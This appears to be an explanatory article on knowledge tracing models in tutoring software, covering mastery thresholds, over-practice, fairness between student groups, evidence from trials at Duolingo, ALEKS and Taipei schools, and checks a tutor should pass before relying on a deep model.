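One reason is that the threshold applies to P(know) for BKT and to the chance of a correct answer for the other models. In the earlier BKT example, a P(know) of 0.80 corresponds to a 0.76 chance of a correct answer, so a threshold of 0.80 is a little stricter for DKT. PFA's coverage on ASSISTments is also far below BKT's, so the drop isn't only due to neural networks.

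Meng and colleagues also smoothed the deep models' scores, to stop single answers from changing them too much:

new score = 0.3 × current prediction + 0.7 × previous score

Suppose a student's score is 0.60 and the model's prediction jumps to 0.90 and stays there. The score rises to 0.69, 0.75, 0.80 (just under the threshold) and then 0.83, so the student passes on the fourth question instead of the first. Many students would run out of questions before then. BKT and PFA had no smoothing, so the models in the table differ in their stopping rules as well as their predictions.

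The BKT results don't reliably show how a well-fitted BKT would behave. Its AUC was between 0.51 and 0.57 on the four datasets, so it barely ranked answers better than chance. On ASSISTments, the sequences that reached 0.80 took an average of only 1.4 questions, while in the earlier BKT example even a student who gets everything right needs two. A tutor with better BKT parameters would probably advance fewer students, which would shrink the gap between BKT and DKT.

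The results for the database course are harder to explain. Meng and colleagues point to its small number of skills (13) and high success rate (71.8%). But Junyi Academy's success rate was almost as high (69.8%), and only about 5% of its sequences reached the threshold with a deep model. Having few skills gives a network more examples of each one, which may allow more confident predictions. Even so, well-calibrated predictions should have left some of the weaker students below 0.80.

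### Whether a stricter threshold selects or teaches

Meng and colleagues also measured how often students correctly answered the next questions, up to five, after first reaching the threshold. On ASSISTments, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 increased this rate by 12 to 14 percentage points for the deep models and by less than half a point for BKT. The results were similar over 10 or 20 questions.

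The deep models' scores therefore separate stronger students from weaker ones. BKT's lack of response to a higher threshold is expected, because the model barely ranks answers and so raising the threshold excludes students almost at random.

But the gain for the deep models doesn't show that a higher threshold helps anyone learn. The researchers applied the thresholds to old logs, in which students practised as much as the original system required. They could measure success after the threshold only for students who reached it, and a higher threshold leaves out more of the weaker students, so the average can rise by 13 points without any student knowing more.

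To weigh success against its costs, the researchers scored each threshold with a utility formula:

utility = success after advancing − a × practice needed − c × (1 − coverage)

The amount of practice is the average number of questions before advancing, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the thresholds. The weight a is how much a school cares about reducing practice, and c is how much it cares about letting students advance. The researchers tried 30 combinations, with a from 0 to 0.20 and c from 0.02 to 0.50.

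In an invented example, a lower threshold gives a success rate of 0.75, coverage of 0.60 and a practice score of 0.2, while a higher threshold gives a success rate of 0.85, coverage of 0.15 and a practice score of 0.6. When a and c are both 0.05, the higher threshold has the better overall score, 0.78 to 0.72. If c rises to 0.30 and a stays the same, the lower threshold has the better score, 0.62 to 0.57.

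The best thresholds varied just as much in the study. Depending on the weights, their averages across the datasets ranged from 0.50 to 0.95 for the deep models and from 0.50 to 0.89 for BKT. In half of the 30 combinations, the averages for BKT and the deep models differed by more than 0.10. When the weights strongly favoured less practice and advancing more students, the average for both was 0.50, the lowest threshold available.

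The formula counts practice only for sequences that reach the threshold, so students who practise for weeks without reaching it add nothing to the practice term. They count only in the last term, and when c is 0.05, cutting coverage from 100% to 10% lowers the result by just 0.045. A 13-point rise in success would easily outweigh that, even though the rise may come entirely from excluding weaker students.

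The researchers also tested using the best threshold for one model with another. With a at 0 and c at 0.05, moving a threshold from BKT or PFA to a deep model lowered utility by 0.060 on average, though the median loss was only 0.008 and the largest was 0.221. The average loss was nearly as large for moves between BKT and PFA (0.058), but only 0.010 for moves among deep models. A developer therefore needs to check the threshold after any change of model, including a change from one older model to another.

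### Over-practice and under-practice

A tutor can give too much practice on one skill and too little on another in the same course. In *Optimizing Mastery Learning by Fast-Forwarding Over-Practice Steps*, Xia, Schmucker and colleagues (2025) measured this for 164 middle-school students who used an equation-solving tutor. They counted a step as over-practice if the student's predicted error rate on the skill was already below 5%. On simple division, students completed an average of 15.4 steps, and 7.8 of them were over-practice. On combining variable terms, they averaged less than one step, and only 7% of students reached mastery. Across all nine skills, about 45% of the steps were over-practice.

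A better model wouldn't have removed all of this over-practice, because each problem involves several skills. A student who needs to practise division must first add 2 to both sides of 3x − 2 = 4, even if they mastered that kind of step weeks ago. Xia and colleagues propose ending a problem early when the student has mastered every skill in the remaining steps. In simulations with the tutor's usual way of choosing problems, this cut over-practice by 36% and left under-practice almost unchanged. It barely reduced over-practice when problems were chosen by a method that favoured easy ones.

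These counts of over-practice depend on the mastery estimate being right. If the model's estimate reaches mastery too early, some of the practice counted as wasted is useful. Xia and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment in which researchers reduced over-practice in a geometry tutor, and students finished sooner without learning significantly less. Matayoshi and colleagues' description of the same experiment adds that the faster group scored slightly lower on a test two weeks later, but the difference could have been due to chance.

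Matayoshi and colleagues had far more data. They work for the company behind ALEKS, an online system that teaches mathematics, chemistry and other subjects. ALEKS uses a points rule instead of a knowledge tracing model. A correct answer earns one point, or two if it directly follows another correct answer, and most wrong answers cost a point. Students master a topic at either 3 or 5 points. The quickest way to reach 3 points is two correct answers in a row, and reaching 5 takes three.

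Between April 2023 and November 2024, ALEKS randomly assigned one of these thresholds for 10% of the topics that students started, which gave nearly 33 million cases. It later tested some students on a randomly chosen topic they had mastered.

| Result | 3 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Share of topics mastered | 80.9% | 78.9% |
| Average time per topic | 5.1 minutes | 6.6 minutes |

Students who had needed 5 points remembered slightly more. Their scores on the later test were just under 3 percentage points higher in the first week and mostly 1 to 2 percentage points higher after six weeks, when students got around 60% right. The stricter threshold took 29% more time for this small gain in memory, and fewer students reached it. A rough estimate from these figures is that, under either threshold, students would master about 49 of every 100 topics they started and still remember them several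 weeks later. The estimate leaves out anything they learned about topics they didn't finish.

The extra practice helped more when a student's first answer on a topic was wrong. The early gap was then more than 4 points, compared with less than 2 when the first answer was right. The practice also helped more on harder topics. A tutor could therefore save time by using a lower mastery threshold for students who start well and keeping the stricter one for those who struggle. ALEKS reviews old topics regularly, which may limit the damage from moving on early. The difference might be larger in a tutor without reviews.

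### Mastery and the next lesson

Students may also need a firm grasp of one skill to learn the next. Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues studied this with Rori, a mathematics tutor that students in seven African countries use through WhatsApp. Each lesson had ten questions on one skill. Rori didn't use a mastery threshold, so students could move on however well they had done. The researchers calculated BKT's estimate of the student's mastery at the end of each lesson and compared it with the student's success in the next lesson on the same topic.

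Students who finished a lesson with a P(know) below 0.30 got 53% of the next lesson right. Those between 0.95 and 0.98 got 69%, and those at 0.98 or above got 83%. The researchers suggest that 0.98 may be a better threshold than 0.95, and that much of what earlier research called over-practice may have been useful.

The 14-point gap between the top two groups mostly reflects differences between the students in them, since strong students tend to do well in both lessons. When the researchers adjusted for differences between students and between problems, the gap fell to 4 points. Even the 4-point gap doesn't prove that more practice caused the better results, because nobody randomly assigned students to thresholds.

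With BKT, raising the threshold to 0.98 may add few questions. In the earlier example it adds one, because a third correct answer takes P(know) from just over 0.95 to 0.99. The same threshold would be useless for DKT on that skill, because DKT predicts the chance of a correct answer, which slips cap at 0.90.

### Unequal results from the same rule

A threshold that works on average can still fail particular groups. Meng and colleagues divided students into four groups by their past success rate. In the most extreme case, sequences from the strongest group were 3.26 times as likely to reach the threshold as sequences from the weakest. Students who know more should advance more often, so this ratio alone doesn't show that the threshold is unfair. It would be unfair if the tutor held back weaker students who had learned the skill, but we can't tell from the logs whether that happened.

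The researchers looked for thresholds that would advance a minimum share of the weakest group's sequences, set between 25% and 50%, while keeping the ratio below 1.5 or 2. In 81% of the combinations of model and dataset, they found a threshold that met the limits they tested. The median loss was 0.072 on the utility scale. Such limits would stop a tutor from holding back most of its weaker students, but they could also advance some students before they are ready.

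A simulation can show which students had learned a skill before advancing. Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, simulated slow learners, with a 5% chance of learning a skill at each question, and fast learners, with a 30% chance. They fitted one BKT model to both groups together, which gave a learning rate of about 10%, and used the 0.95 threshold to decide when students advanced. The table compares this threshold with other rules. Extra questions are those that students answered after they had learned the skill.

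| Stopping rule | Slow learners who advanced without the skill | Fast learners who advanced without the skill | Extra questions, slow learners | Extra questions, fast learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One BKT model for everyone | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| The right BKT model for each group | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Three correct in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Five correct in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 | 9.8 |

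The shared model overestimates slow learners and underestimates fast ones. Corbett and Anderson had noticed the same thing with real students, as those who made many errors got more exercises than others but still fewer than they needed. Even so, the shared model did much better than giving everyone the same amount of practice. A tutor that gave everyone the same amount would have to set about 46 unnecessary questions per student to get an equally small gap.

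Fitting separate models to the two groups nearly closed the gap, but only because the simulated students learned as BKT assumes. Doroudi and Brunskill also simulated students who improved gradually. When these students reached mastery according to BKT, the chance of answering the next question correctly was 49% for slow learners and 60% for fast learners. Fitting a separate model to each group left the gap at 11 points. BKT cannot represent partial knowledge, so the fitted models treated many errors as slips, with a slip rate above 0.40. As a result, the tutor discounted mistakes that showed the student was still learning.

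A model that learns a student's pace from earlier skills could do better. Tschiatschek and colleagues built a version of BKT that assigns probabilities to a student being fast or slow and updates them after each answer. Over 20 skills, fast and slow simulated students both learned about 97% of the material. DKT also receives a student's answers on earlier skills, so it has the information needed to adjust to their pace, but its failure in the same study gives some reason to doubt that it does so in practice.

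Equal prediction accuracy doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. Tschiatschek and colleagues simulated two groups that differed in how fast they learned and how often they guessed correctly. They chose a single set of BKT parameters that gave both groups an AUC of 0.67. With a mastery threshold of 0.95, one group learned 29% of the skills and the other 75%. When each group's model used that group's true parameters, the AUCs differed (0.74 and 0.67), but both groups learned 96% of the skills.

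### Differences between groups in deep models

Most research on fairness in knowledge tracing has used BKT. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested DKT, DKVMN, SAKT and AKT on 15.9 million answers from Eedi, a mathematics platform. They compared students who qualified for free school meals or similar support, a common sign of low family income in the UK, with students who didn't. AUC was lower for the poorer students, by 0.018 with DKT, DKVMN and SAKT and by 0.023 with AKT. These gaps are small but very unlikely to be due to chance.

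AKT had both the largest gap and the highest overall AUC, 0.807 compared with 0.765 for DKT. When the researchers removed AKT's representation of question difficulty, its AUC fell to 0.766 and the gap shrank to about the size of the other models' gaps. They conclude that AKT's accuracy comes with some harm to disadvantaged students. But AKT's gap was only 0.005 larger than DKT's, while its overall AUC was 0.042 higher, so AKT almost certainly ranked the poorer students' answers better than DKT did, though the improvement was smaller than for other students.

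The researchers did not study decisions to advance students, but they did apply a cut-off, treating any estimate above 0.5 as a prediction that the student would answer correctly. They compared how often estimates exceeded this cut-off for poorer students and for the others, looking separately at correct and wrong answers. The larger of the two gaps was about 9 percentage points for every model. Some difference is expected, because the poorer students answered 53% of questions correctly and the others 60%. A mastery threshold would be higher than 0.5 and would apply to a whole sequence of answers, so the effect on advancement could be larger or smaller. Without a study of actual decisions, Dang and colleagues do not claim that the gaps harm students.

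Researchers tried two standard remedies during training. One gave more weight to under-represented combinations of group and result, and the other penalised the network if a student's group could be inferred from its hidden state. On the Eedi data, neither made any real difference to the gap between poorer students and the rest.

Results also varied by dataset and by skill. The models treated boys and girls almost equally on Eedi, but predicted women's results less well than men's on data from the Open University, a British distance-learning university. For AKT on Eedi, the researchers measured the area between the two income groups' accuracy curves, which is 0 if the model ranks both groups' answers equally well at every cut-off. The area was 0.023 overall but 0.122 on the worst skill. Small samples exaggerate differences on single skills, but up to 39 of the 195 skills tested still showed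 a gap after the researchers allowed for chance. On those skills, a tutor could misjudge poorer students much more often than its overall figures suggest.

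## Evidence from tutoring systems in use

Researchers can use old logs and simulations to estimate how a model would behave in a tutor, but only a trial with real students can show whether it improves learning. Duolingo and ALEKS have both used neural networks with large numbers of students, mostly to choose exercises or assess what students know rather than to decide when a student has mastered a skill. In a 2025 trial in Taipei, adaptive practice improved exam results, but the system used a different kind of model from DKT.

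### Where companies use neural networks

In 2023, Baker and colleagues observed that most large-scale learning software still ran on older algorithms such as BKT. In their view, one key reason is that newer models don't estimate what students can do outside the system, which teachers need to know.

The language app Duolingo is an exception. *How Duolingo's AI Learns What You Need to Learn*, an IEEE Spectrum article by three people who worked on the app's model, Birdbrain, describes two versions of it. The first, from 2020, was a regression that worked much like Elo ratings. The second is an LSTM, the type of network used in the more elaborate form of DKT. It compresses a learner's history into 40 numbers and updates them after every exercise. Duolingo switched to it entirely in May 2022.

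Duolingo's Birdbrain predicts the chance that a learner will get a given exercise right, and the app uses these predictions to pick exercises that are neither too easy nor too hard. In VentureBeat's *How Duolingo uses AI in every part of its app*, co-founder Luis von Ahn said Birdbrain might give a learner a 93% chance on a particular sentence but offers "no explanation about what you know". Duolingo's *Learning how to help you learn* describes a separate system that estimated how well each learner knew each word. Duolingo's engineers thought mastery learning might not be the best fit for languages, because a single exercise can involve vocabulary, tense and grammatical gender at once.

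Choosing exercises of suitable difficulty is a good use for a deep model, because it requires the probability that the learner will answer correctly, which is what the model is trained to predict. A poor prediction gives the learner an exercise that is too easy or too hard, but it doesn't end their practice on a skill they haven't learned.

ALEKS uses a points rule to decide when students have mastered a topic, but it has developed neural networks for other tasks. One helps choose the topics for Knowledge Checks, which are periodic progress tests, by identifying topics that students are likely to have forgotten.

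Recurrent networks could shorten ALEKS's placement test, which recommends one of six levels of college mathematics. In *Are We There Yet?*, Matayoshi, Cosyn and Uzun (2021) trained networks on most of a set of 1.4 million past tests. After each question, the network predicts which level the full 29-question test would recommend, and the test can stop once the prediction is reliable enough. This would cut the average length by more than 26%, to about 21 questions. The researchers tested the rule on past data and discussed its adoption as a hypothetical, so the paper isn't evidence of a deployed system. The network also predicts the full test's recommendation, so even a perfect network would repeat that test's mistakes.

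### What the companies report about learning

Duolingo ran controlled tests before adopting each version of Birdbrain. It measured engagement by the time learners spent on tasks, and learning by how quickly they advanced to harder material. Its engineers say both measures rose when Birdbrain replaced the older rules, and rose again when the neural network replaced the regression. They give no figures, so readers can't tell how large the improvements were.

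Duolingo's measure of learning is also hard to separate from engagement, because people who spend more time in the app usually get further through it. And since Birdbrain helps choose the exercises, a version that introduced harder material sooner might raise the measure even if learners remembered no more Spanish. Scores on a language test outside the app would be better evidence.

The second comparison changed the data as well as the model. The first Birdbrain updated its estimates once a day and received no data from the roughly 20% of lessons that learners abandoned. The second updates within minutes and receives answers during the lesson. The old regression might also have improved if Duolingo had given it fresher and more complete data.

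*ALEKS Innovations*, a short research summary from ALEKS's owner, McGraw Hill, reports that students learn 9% more on average with the new Knowledge Checks. The company doesn't explain how it measured learning. It also shortened the tests and added a delay before some topics come up again, so it's unclear how much of the gain, if any, came from the neural network.

### The Taipei trial

The trial in Taipei measured learning with an exam outside the practice system. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which took place in ten high schools during a five-month Python course. All the students had the same videos, practice problems and chatbot, which was instructed not to give away answers. The researchers randomly assigned each student to a control group, which worked through the problems in a fixed order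 from easy to hard, or an adaptive group, for which an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem. Every student had to do at least two medium, two hard and two very hard problems in each of the ten modules.

At the end, students took a two-hour exam on paper, without devices, and external graders marked it. Among the 770 students in the main analysis, the control group averaged 32 out of 100 and the adaptive group scored 3.6 points higher. This is a gain of 0.16 standard deviations, or 0.15 after adjusting for students' backgrounds. The 95% interval for the adjusted figure runs from about 0.02 to 0.28, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate.

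The researchers left out 94 of the 1,047 enrolled students who didn't take the exam and 29 whom the organisers flagged for cheating, as they had planned. They also left out 154 final-year students, whose course ran on a faster schedule. Because of technical delays, the algorithm was working for only about half of that course. This is a sensible reason to exclude them, but including them reduces the gain to about 0.11, which is no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

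Chung and colleagues equate 0.15 standard deviations with six to nine months of schooling by assuming that students normally gain 0.20 to 0.30 standard deviations a year. That range comes from research on schooling in general and may not apply to a five-month programming course in which more than half of the students were beginners.

The beginners gained 0.22 standard deviations and students with some Python experience gained 0.01, but the difference between the two groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.066). Adaptive practice may well help beginners more, since a fixed order can move too fast or too slowly for them.

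Both groups completed almost the same number of problems, but the adaptive group spent more time on them and made more attempts. In a statistical analysis, this extra effort accounted for nearly all the gain. The researchers don't treat this as proof that effort caused the gain. They didn't assign effort at random, so something else about the students who tried harder could explain their better results.

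The adaptive group also got harder problems on average. To rule this out as the explanation for its gain, Chung and colleagues turned to an earlier pilot in which the software had set the difficulty at random, with usable data for only 28 students. An average difficulty one level higher (out of four) was associated with exam scores 0.42 standard deviations higher, with a standard error of 0.36. This estimate is too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a large one. A fixed order that moved everyone on to harder problems sooner might therefore have produced part of the gain without estimating anyone's knowledge.

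The trial also can't show whether the chatbot helped, because both groups had it. The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* (2026) notes that chatbots designed not to give away answers haven't consistently produced better results than learning without AI.

### The model behind the Taipei result

The Taipei algorithm estimated knowledge without BKT or DKT. A language model read each student's submissions and counted the attempts that changed the program's logic, ignoring typos and formatting. The researchers chose this method because students could resubmit their code until it worked and rarely succeeded on the first try, often because of small typing errors. Marking only the first try would have made nearly everyone look as if they had learned nothing.

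The algorithm assumes that the number of attempts a student needs falls with practice towards a personal minimum:

new attempts = minimum + (old attempts − minimum) × e^(−speed × (1.2 + difficulty))

Speed is how fast the student learns, and difficulty runs from 0 for an easy problem to 3 for a very hard one. The expected number of attempts is for a standard task, and it is higher for a harder problem. If a student starts at 4 attempts, with a minimum of 1 and a speed of 0.3, the expected number falls to 3.1 after one easy problem or to 1.9 after one very hard problem. The formula assumes that harder problems teach more. The researchers based it on patterns in their pilot data.

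A new student's starting point, minimum and speed are unknown, so the software estimates them with a particle filter. It keeps a list of possible combinations of these three values, taken from earlier students' records, and gives each one a weight. After every problem, it raises the weights of the combinations that best predicted how many attempts the student needed.

Suppose a student is either a fast learner, with a speed of 0.5, or a slow learner, with a speed of 0.1, and each possibility has a weight of 50%. Both start at 4 attempts and have a minimum of 1. After an easy problem, the model predicts about 2.4 attempts for the fast learner and 3.3 for the slow one. If the student needs 2, the weight on "fast" rises to 57%. A single problem provides little evidence, so another model sets the initial weights from the student's earlier modules, including their chatbot use.

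The algorithm then simulates the next ten problems and chooses the difficulty that should best match the student's level. It has no mastery threshold, and students normally did 15 problems per module regardless of its estimates. The trial therefore supports adapting the difficulty of practice, but it doesn't test whether a model can be used to decide when practice should stop.

The trial also can't show that the chatbot conversations improved the estimates, because no group had adaptive practice without them. In a simulation, the algorithm scored 0.942 out of 1 for matching difficulty to students' levels, and 0.935 when its starting weights didn't use the chatbot and code-edit data. A version of BKT scored 0.673 and an LSTM-based policy 0.898. The simulated students followed the researchers' own formula, so this comparison favours their algorithm.

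### BKT and a deep network in a logic tutor

A smaller trial compared BKT with a deep network in the same tutor. In *Adaptive Scaffolding for Cognitive Engagement in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Tithi, Alam and colleagues (2026) studied 113 university students learning to write logical proofs. The tutor had ordinary problems, guided examples in which students filled in missing steps, and "buggy" examples in which they found and fixed mistakes.

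For the control group, the tutor chose among the three types at random. The BKT group also got ordinary problems at random, but BKT chose the kind of example. Students got guided examples if they were behind past students on the rules they needed, and buggy examples if they were ahead. For the third group, a deep reinforcement learning network chose among all three types. It had learned from earlier students' records which choices tended to lead to high test scores in little time.

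| Group | Posttest score | Accuracy with logic rules | Minutes per test problem | Ordinary problems | Guided examples | Buggy examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 65.7 | 72.1 | 11.8 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| BKT | 72.3 | 74.8 | 10.8 | 43% | 25% | 31% |
| Deep network | 72.5 | 74.7 | 10.7 | 35% | 60% | 4% |

Both adaptive groups scored significantly higher than the control group, and didn't differ significantly from each other. The BKT group had nearly the same mix of problems as the control group, so its gain, if real, came from matching the type of example to the student. The deep network's students got a very different mix, but their average score was almost the same as the BKT group's.

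The score combines accuracy, speed and proof length. Accuracy alone didn't differ significantly among the three groups, so some of the gain came from faster and shorter solutions. The analysis accounted for differences between the six test problems but not between students. It treated six answers from one student almost like answers from six students, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

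The deep network took in 74 measures of the student's work, some of them mastery estimates, and output a type of problem. It didn't estimate the student's knowledge, so it wasn't a knowledge tracing model. The posttest was part of the tutor, so the trial doesn't show how the students would have done on a separate exam.

Random choice is also a weak baseline. Chung and colleagues list a 2024 trial by some of the same researchers, in which 212 undergraduates worked on either problems chosen by deep reinforcement learning or problems of increasing difficulty. Deep reinforcement learning produced no significant gain in test scores.

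### Why whole-system trials can't credit the model

Chung and colleagues list 31 entries for trials of adaptive learning and don't name DKT as the method of adapting in any of them. They searched partly with AI research tools, so the list may have gaps. Two of the trials, with 73 and 69 students, compared BKT-based practice with a fixed problem order, and neither found a significant difference. If each trial split its students evenly, it could reliably detect only gains of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more, which is over four times the gain in Taipei. These results therefore don't show that BKT is useless for choosing problems.

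Many of the larger trials compared a whole product with a school's usual teaching. One of them tested Doodle Learning, a practice platform that personalised work using rules rather than a deep model, with about 1,900 children aged 10 to 12 in Belize. It found a significant improvement in English but not in mathematics. A trial of Eedi with 2,901 secondary students in the UK found a significant gain in mathematics. Eedi used a partial variational autoencoder, a neural network that can predict a student's missing answers from the ones they have given.

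Eedi's result is encouraging for the platform, but it doesn't show that the network caused the gain. Students who use a new platform also get different questions, explanations and feedback, and may practise more. If better explanations raised scores by 0.15 standard deviations and the knowledge model added nothing, the trial result would be the same as if the model had caused the whole gain. A good model could also appear to fail if the product's lessons were poor.

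Several trials of the mathematics program Cognitive Tutor and one of ASSISTments also gave teachers extra training. Chung and colleagues note that such support makes it hard to attribute the results to the adaptive method. The Taipei trial avoided most of these problems by keeping the videos, chatbot and problem bank the same, but it still compared an entire adaptive method with a fixed order, so a simpler estimate might have worked just as well as the particle filter.

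### Changing only the model

ALEKS ran a trial that came close to isolating the model's effect. Students starting a course answer up to 30 questions, which ALEKS uses to estimate which of several hundred topics they know. Its older engine used a map of prerequisites, so a correct answer on solving equations also counted as evidence that the student knew the simpler skills involved. The developers built a neural network that follows the same map. From December 2021 to February 2022, they randomly assigned classes to either the older engine or the neural network.

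Each assessment included one extra question on a randomly chosen topic, and the answer didn't affect the student's result. This gave the developers a fair check of both engines, because neither had chosen the question. The table shows the results from nearly 39,000 middle-school mathematics assessments. Both engines had used the same training data.

| Measure | Older engine | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
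| AUC on the extra question | 0.875 | 0.894 |
| Correct answers on topics classed as known | 78.8% | 79.2% |
| Correct answers on topics classed as unknown | 10.6% | 8.8% |
| Topics credited to the median student | 85 | 98 |

The network credited the median student with 13 more topics without becoming less accurate about them. That could save students from working through material they already know. But the developers measured the assessment's accuracy, not how much students had learned by the end of the course. The assessment also takes place before any teaching, so it doesn't test whether the network can track what students know as they learn.

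Duolingo's second test of Birdbrain has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It followed people as they learned, but it changed both the model and the flow of data, and it measured progress inside the app. The closest match on Chung and colleagues' list is a 2018 trial with 92 seventh-graders, which didn't involve DKT. It compared another method of choosing questions with BKT and with asking questions in order of increasing difficulty, and found no significant difference.

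To test whether DKT improves learning more than BKT, researchers would randomly assign students to a tutor that runs one model or the other, with the same lessons, hints, questions, data and update speed. The developers would have to set a separate mastery threshold for each model beforehand, because the same threshold can advance most students under BKT and very few under DKT. They could choose thresholds that give students the same average amount of practice under both models. Any difference in learning would then come from how each model distributed practice among students and skills.

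All the students, including those who never reached the threshold, would need to take the same test outside the tutor, once soon after practice and again some weeks later. In ALEKS's threshold experiment, the later test covered only topics that students had mastered, which makes it harder to compare everyone who started.

The trial would need many students, because two sensible models will often make the same decision. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% level, the number needed is roughly

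students per group = 15.7 / (difference in standard deviations)²

Detecting a difference as large as the one in Taipei, 0.15, requires about 700 students per group, and detecting a difference of 0.05 requires about 6,300. A pretest that explains half of the variation in the final scores would halve both numbers.

Developers could compare the models with fewer students by focusing on decisions where the models disagree. The tutor would run both models for every student. When one model would advance the student and the other would continue practice, the tutor would choose between them at random and test the student on that skill a few weeks later.

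Suppose the models disagree on one decision in ten, and following the better one raises the later success rate in those cases from 60% to 70%. The average across all skills then rises by only 1 percentage point. If students' average scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, that is 0.05 standard deviations, and an ordinary trial would need the 6,300 students per group to detect it. Testing only the disagreements would take about 350 cases per model, or somewhat more if many came from the same students. The developers would also have to record the extra practice time, because a model that always continues practice could look better if they compared only test scores. This shorter trial would miss benefits that build up over a course, such as learning fractions more easily after learning decimals well, so a company would still need the larger trial to claim them.

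## What a tutoring system should show before relying on a deep model

Few companies will run a trial with 6,300 students per group every time they change a model. Without one, the evidence they need depends on how the tutor will use the model's estimates. A model may be good enough to choose the next exercise but not to decide who moves on to algebra.

Educational testing has a long-standing principle for such cases, set out in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which is published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. The *Standards* defines validity as the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. A reading test may be valid for finding children who need extra help but invalid for judging their teachers, so the test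 has to be validated for each use.

Knowledge tracing models need separate evidence for each use. Duolingo's tests of Birdbrain are evidence about choosing exercises, but they don't show that a teacher could use the network to find out which words a learner knows. A company that calls its model "validated" should state for which decision and which students.

### Why some uses need stronger evidence

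| Use of the estimate | Typical cost of an error | How the error comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting the next exercise | A minute or two on an exercise that is too easy or too hard | The student's answer corrects the estimate |
| Reporting mastery to a teacher | A wasted lesson, or a gap that nobody reteaches | The teacher compares the report with classwork |
| Holding a student back | Hours of unneeded practice and missed new material | Often it doesn't, because the student never gets harder work |
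| Grading | An unfair mark, and perhaps the wrong course next year | Someone appeals or retests the student |

Suppose a model is wrong about 50 students out of 1,000. If each error makes a student spend one minute on an unsuitable exercise, the students lose 50 minutes in total. If each error holds a student back for five hours, they lose 250 hours. For the second kind of error to do no more harm than the first, it would have to be 300 times rarer.

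A tutoring system also needs stronger evidence before using a model for decisions that are hard to reverse if wrong. A student who moves on too early will probably struggle with the next skill, which gives the tutor a chance to detect the mistake. But if the tutor wrongly holds a student back, the student may have no way to show that they are ready to move on.

The costs of the two errors determine where the mastery threshold should be. Let A be the cost of advancing a student who lacks the skill and H the cost of holding back a student who has it. Advancing has the lower expected cost when

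(1 − P(know)) × A < P(know) × H, or P(know) > A / (A + H)

A threshold of 0.95 makes sense if advancing a student too early does 19 times as much harm as holding back one who knows the skill. If it does only four times as much harm, perhaps because the course reviews old skills regularly, the threshold should be 0.80. These thresholds are right only if the model's probabilities are accurate. If only 80% of the students whom a model puts at 0.95 know the skill, a school that sets its threshold at 0.95 is in effect using 0.80.

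### A set of checks

Each check in the table has a measure and a failure that it would catch. Earlier sections explained several of them.

| Check | Measure | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | AUC before and after removing duplicate rows | A model that copies answers it wouldn't have in class |
| Later term and new schools | AUC and calibration error for each term and school | A model that fits one year's or one school's habits |
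| Changing the last answer | Share of histories where a correct answer gives a lower estimate than a wrong one | Estimates that move the wrong way |
| Calibration by skill and for weaker students | Gap between predicted and actual success | Overestimating the students who most need help |
| Delayed test outside the tutor | Scores of students just above and just below the threshold | A threshold that passes students who don't retain the skill |
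| Advancement decisions | Advancement coverage and practice per skill, for each group | A threshold that holds back nearly everyone, or one group |
| Simple model alongside | Difference in accuracy, and share of decisions on which the models disagree | A deep model that adds nothing, or a sudden fault |
| Monitoring | Predicted minus actual success each month | Errors that appear after new questions or a new curriculum |
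| Revalidation | Decisions that change when old and new models process the same records | A replacement with the same AUC that treats students differently |
| Teacher override | Time to settle a challenge, and students' later results | Students stuck because of a wrong estimate |

A company that uses a deep model to suggest exercises could reasonably stop at clean data, a later-term test, a comparison with a simple model, and monitoring. Before it reports mastery to teachers, it should add the last-answer test, calibration, a delayed test, and a test in schools that supplied no training data. A tutor that uses the model to hold students back needs every check in the table, and it should also go through a pilot that randomly assigns students to the old or the new model.

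Using a model to grade students requires different evidence, because students behave differently when practice counts. A student who would otherwise try a hard problem and get it wrong might ask a friend for the answer if the mistake would lower a grade. Testing a model on records of ungraded practice wouldn't measure how it handles this. Practice records also include mistakes students made while still learning, so a short exam is usually a better basis for grades.

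### Later terms and new schools

To test whether a model will still work next year, a developer can train it on records up to June, freeze the model and its thresholds, and score it on records from September to December. A random split of students doesn't test this. Adjusting the thresholds after seeing the autumn results would invalidate the test, because in real use the thresholds have to be set before the results are available.

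Records can change even if students learn the same way as before. Zhang and colleagues compared models on ASSISTments data from 2019 to 2024 and describe how the platform changed after 2009. In the older data, a problem set usually covered one skill, and students left it after three correct answers in a row. In the newer data, teachers could mix skills and choose their own rules for advancing, and the students in the study averaged 26 problems per skill. A network trained on the older records would have had few long runs of correct answers to learn from.

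The developer should separately test the model on new schools by leaving each school out of training in turn, and report the worst result as well as the average. Classmates share a teacher, a textbook and an order of topics, so a model trained on half of a class has an advantage in predicting the other half. This matters more for DKT than for PFA, because DKT can learn the order in which students meet different skills. Suppose students answer correctly 90% of the time in nine schools and 70% of the time in a tenth, and the model predicts 90% everywhere. The average across schools is 88%, close to the prediction, but the prediction for the tenth school is 20 percentage points too high.

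The number of schools can matter more than the number of students. If each school contributes m students and a share r of the variation in results lies between schools, then

effective number of students = total students / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With 2,000 students spread evenly across ten schools and a within-school correlation r of 0.05, the effective sample size is 2,000 / 10.95, or about 183. Adding 100 students from each school would raise it only to about 188, while adding ten more schools of the same size would double it.

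Published research can't replace a local test. Krivich and colleagues found that 82.1% of the studies they reviewed used ASSISTments data. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* acknowledges that its own results, which come from two datasets from one platform, are not evidence about other platforms.

Privacy rules can make local tests difficult because they may prevent schools from sharing students' records with a company. Zhang and colleagues describe a possible solution called SafeInsights, a research service that was still under development when they wrote. Researchers send their code to the organisation that holds the records, which runs it and returns only summary results. A district could test a company's model in a similar way.

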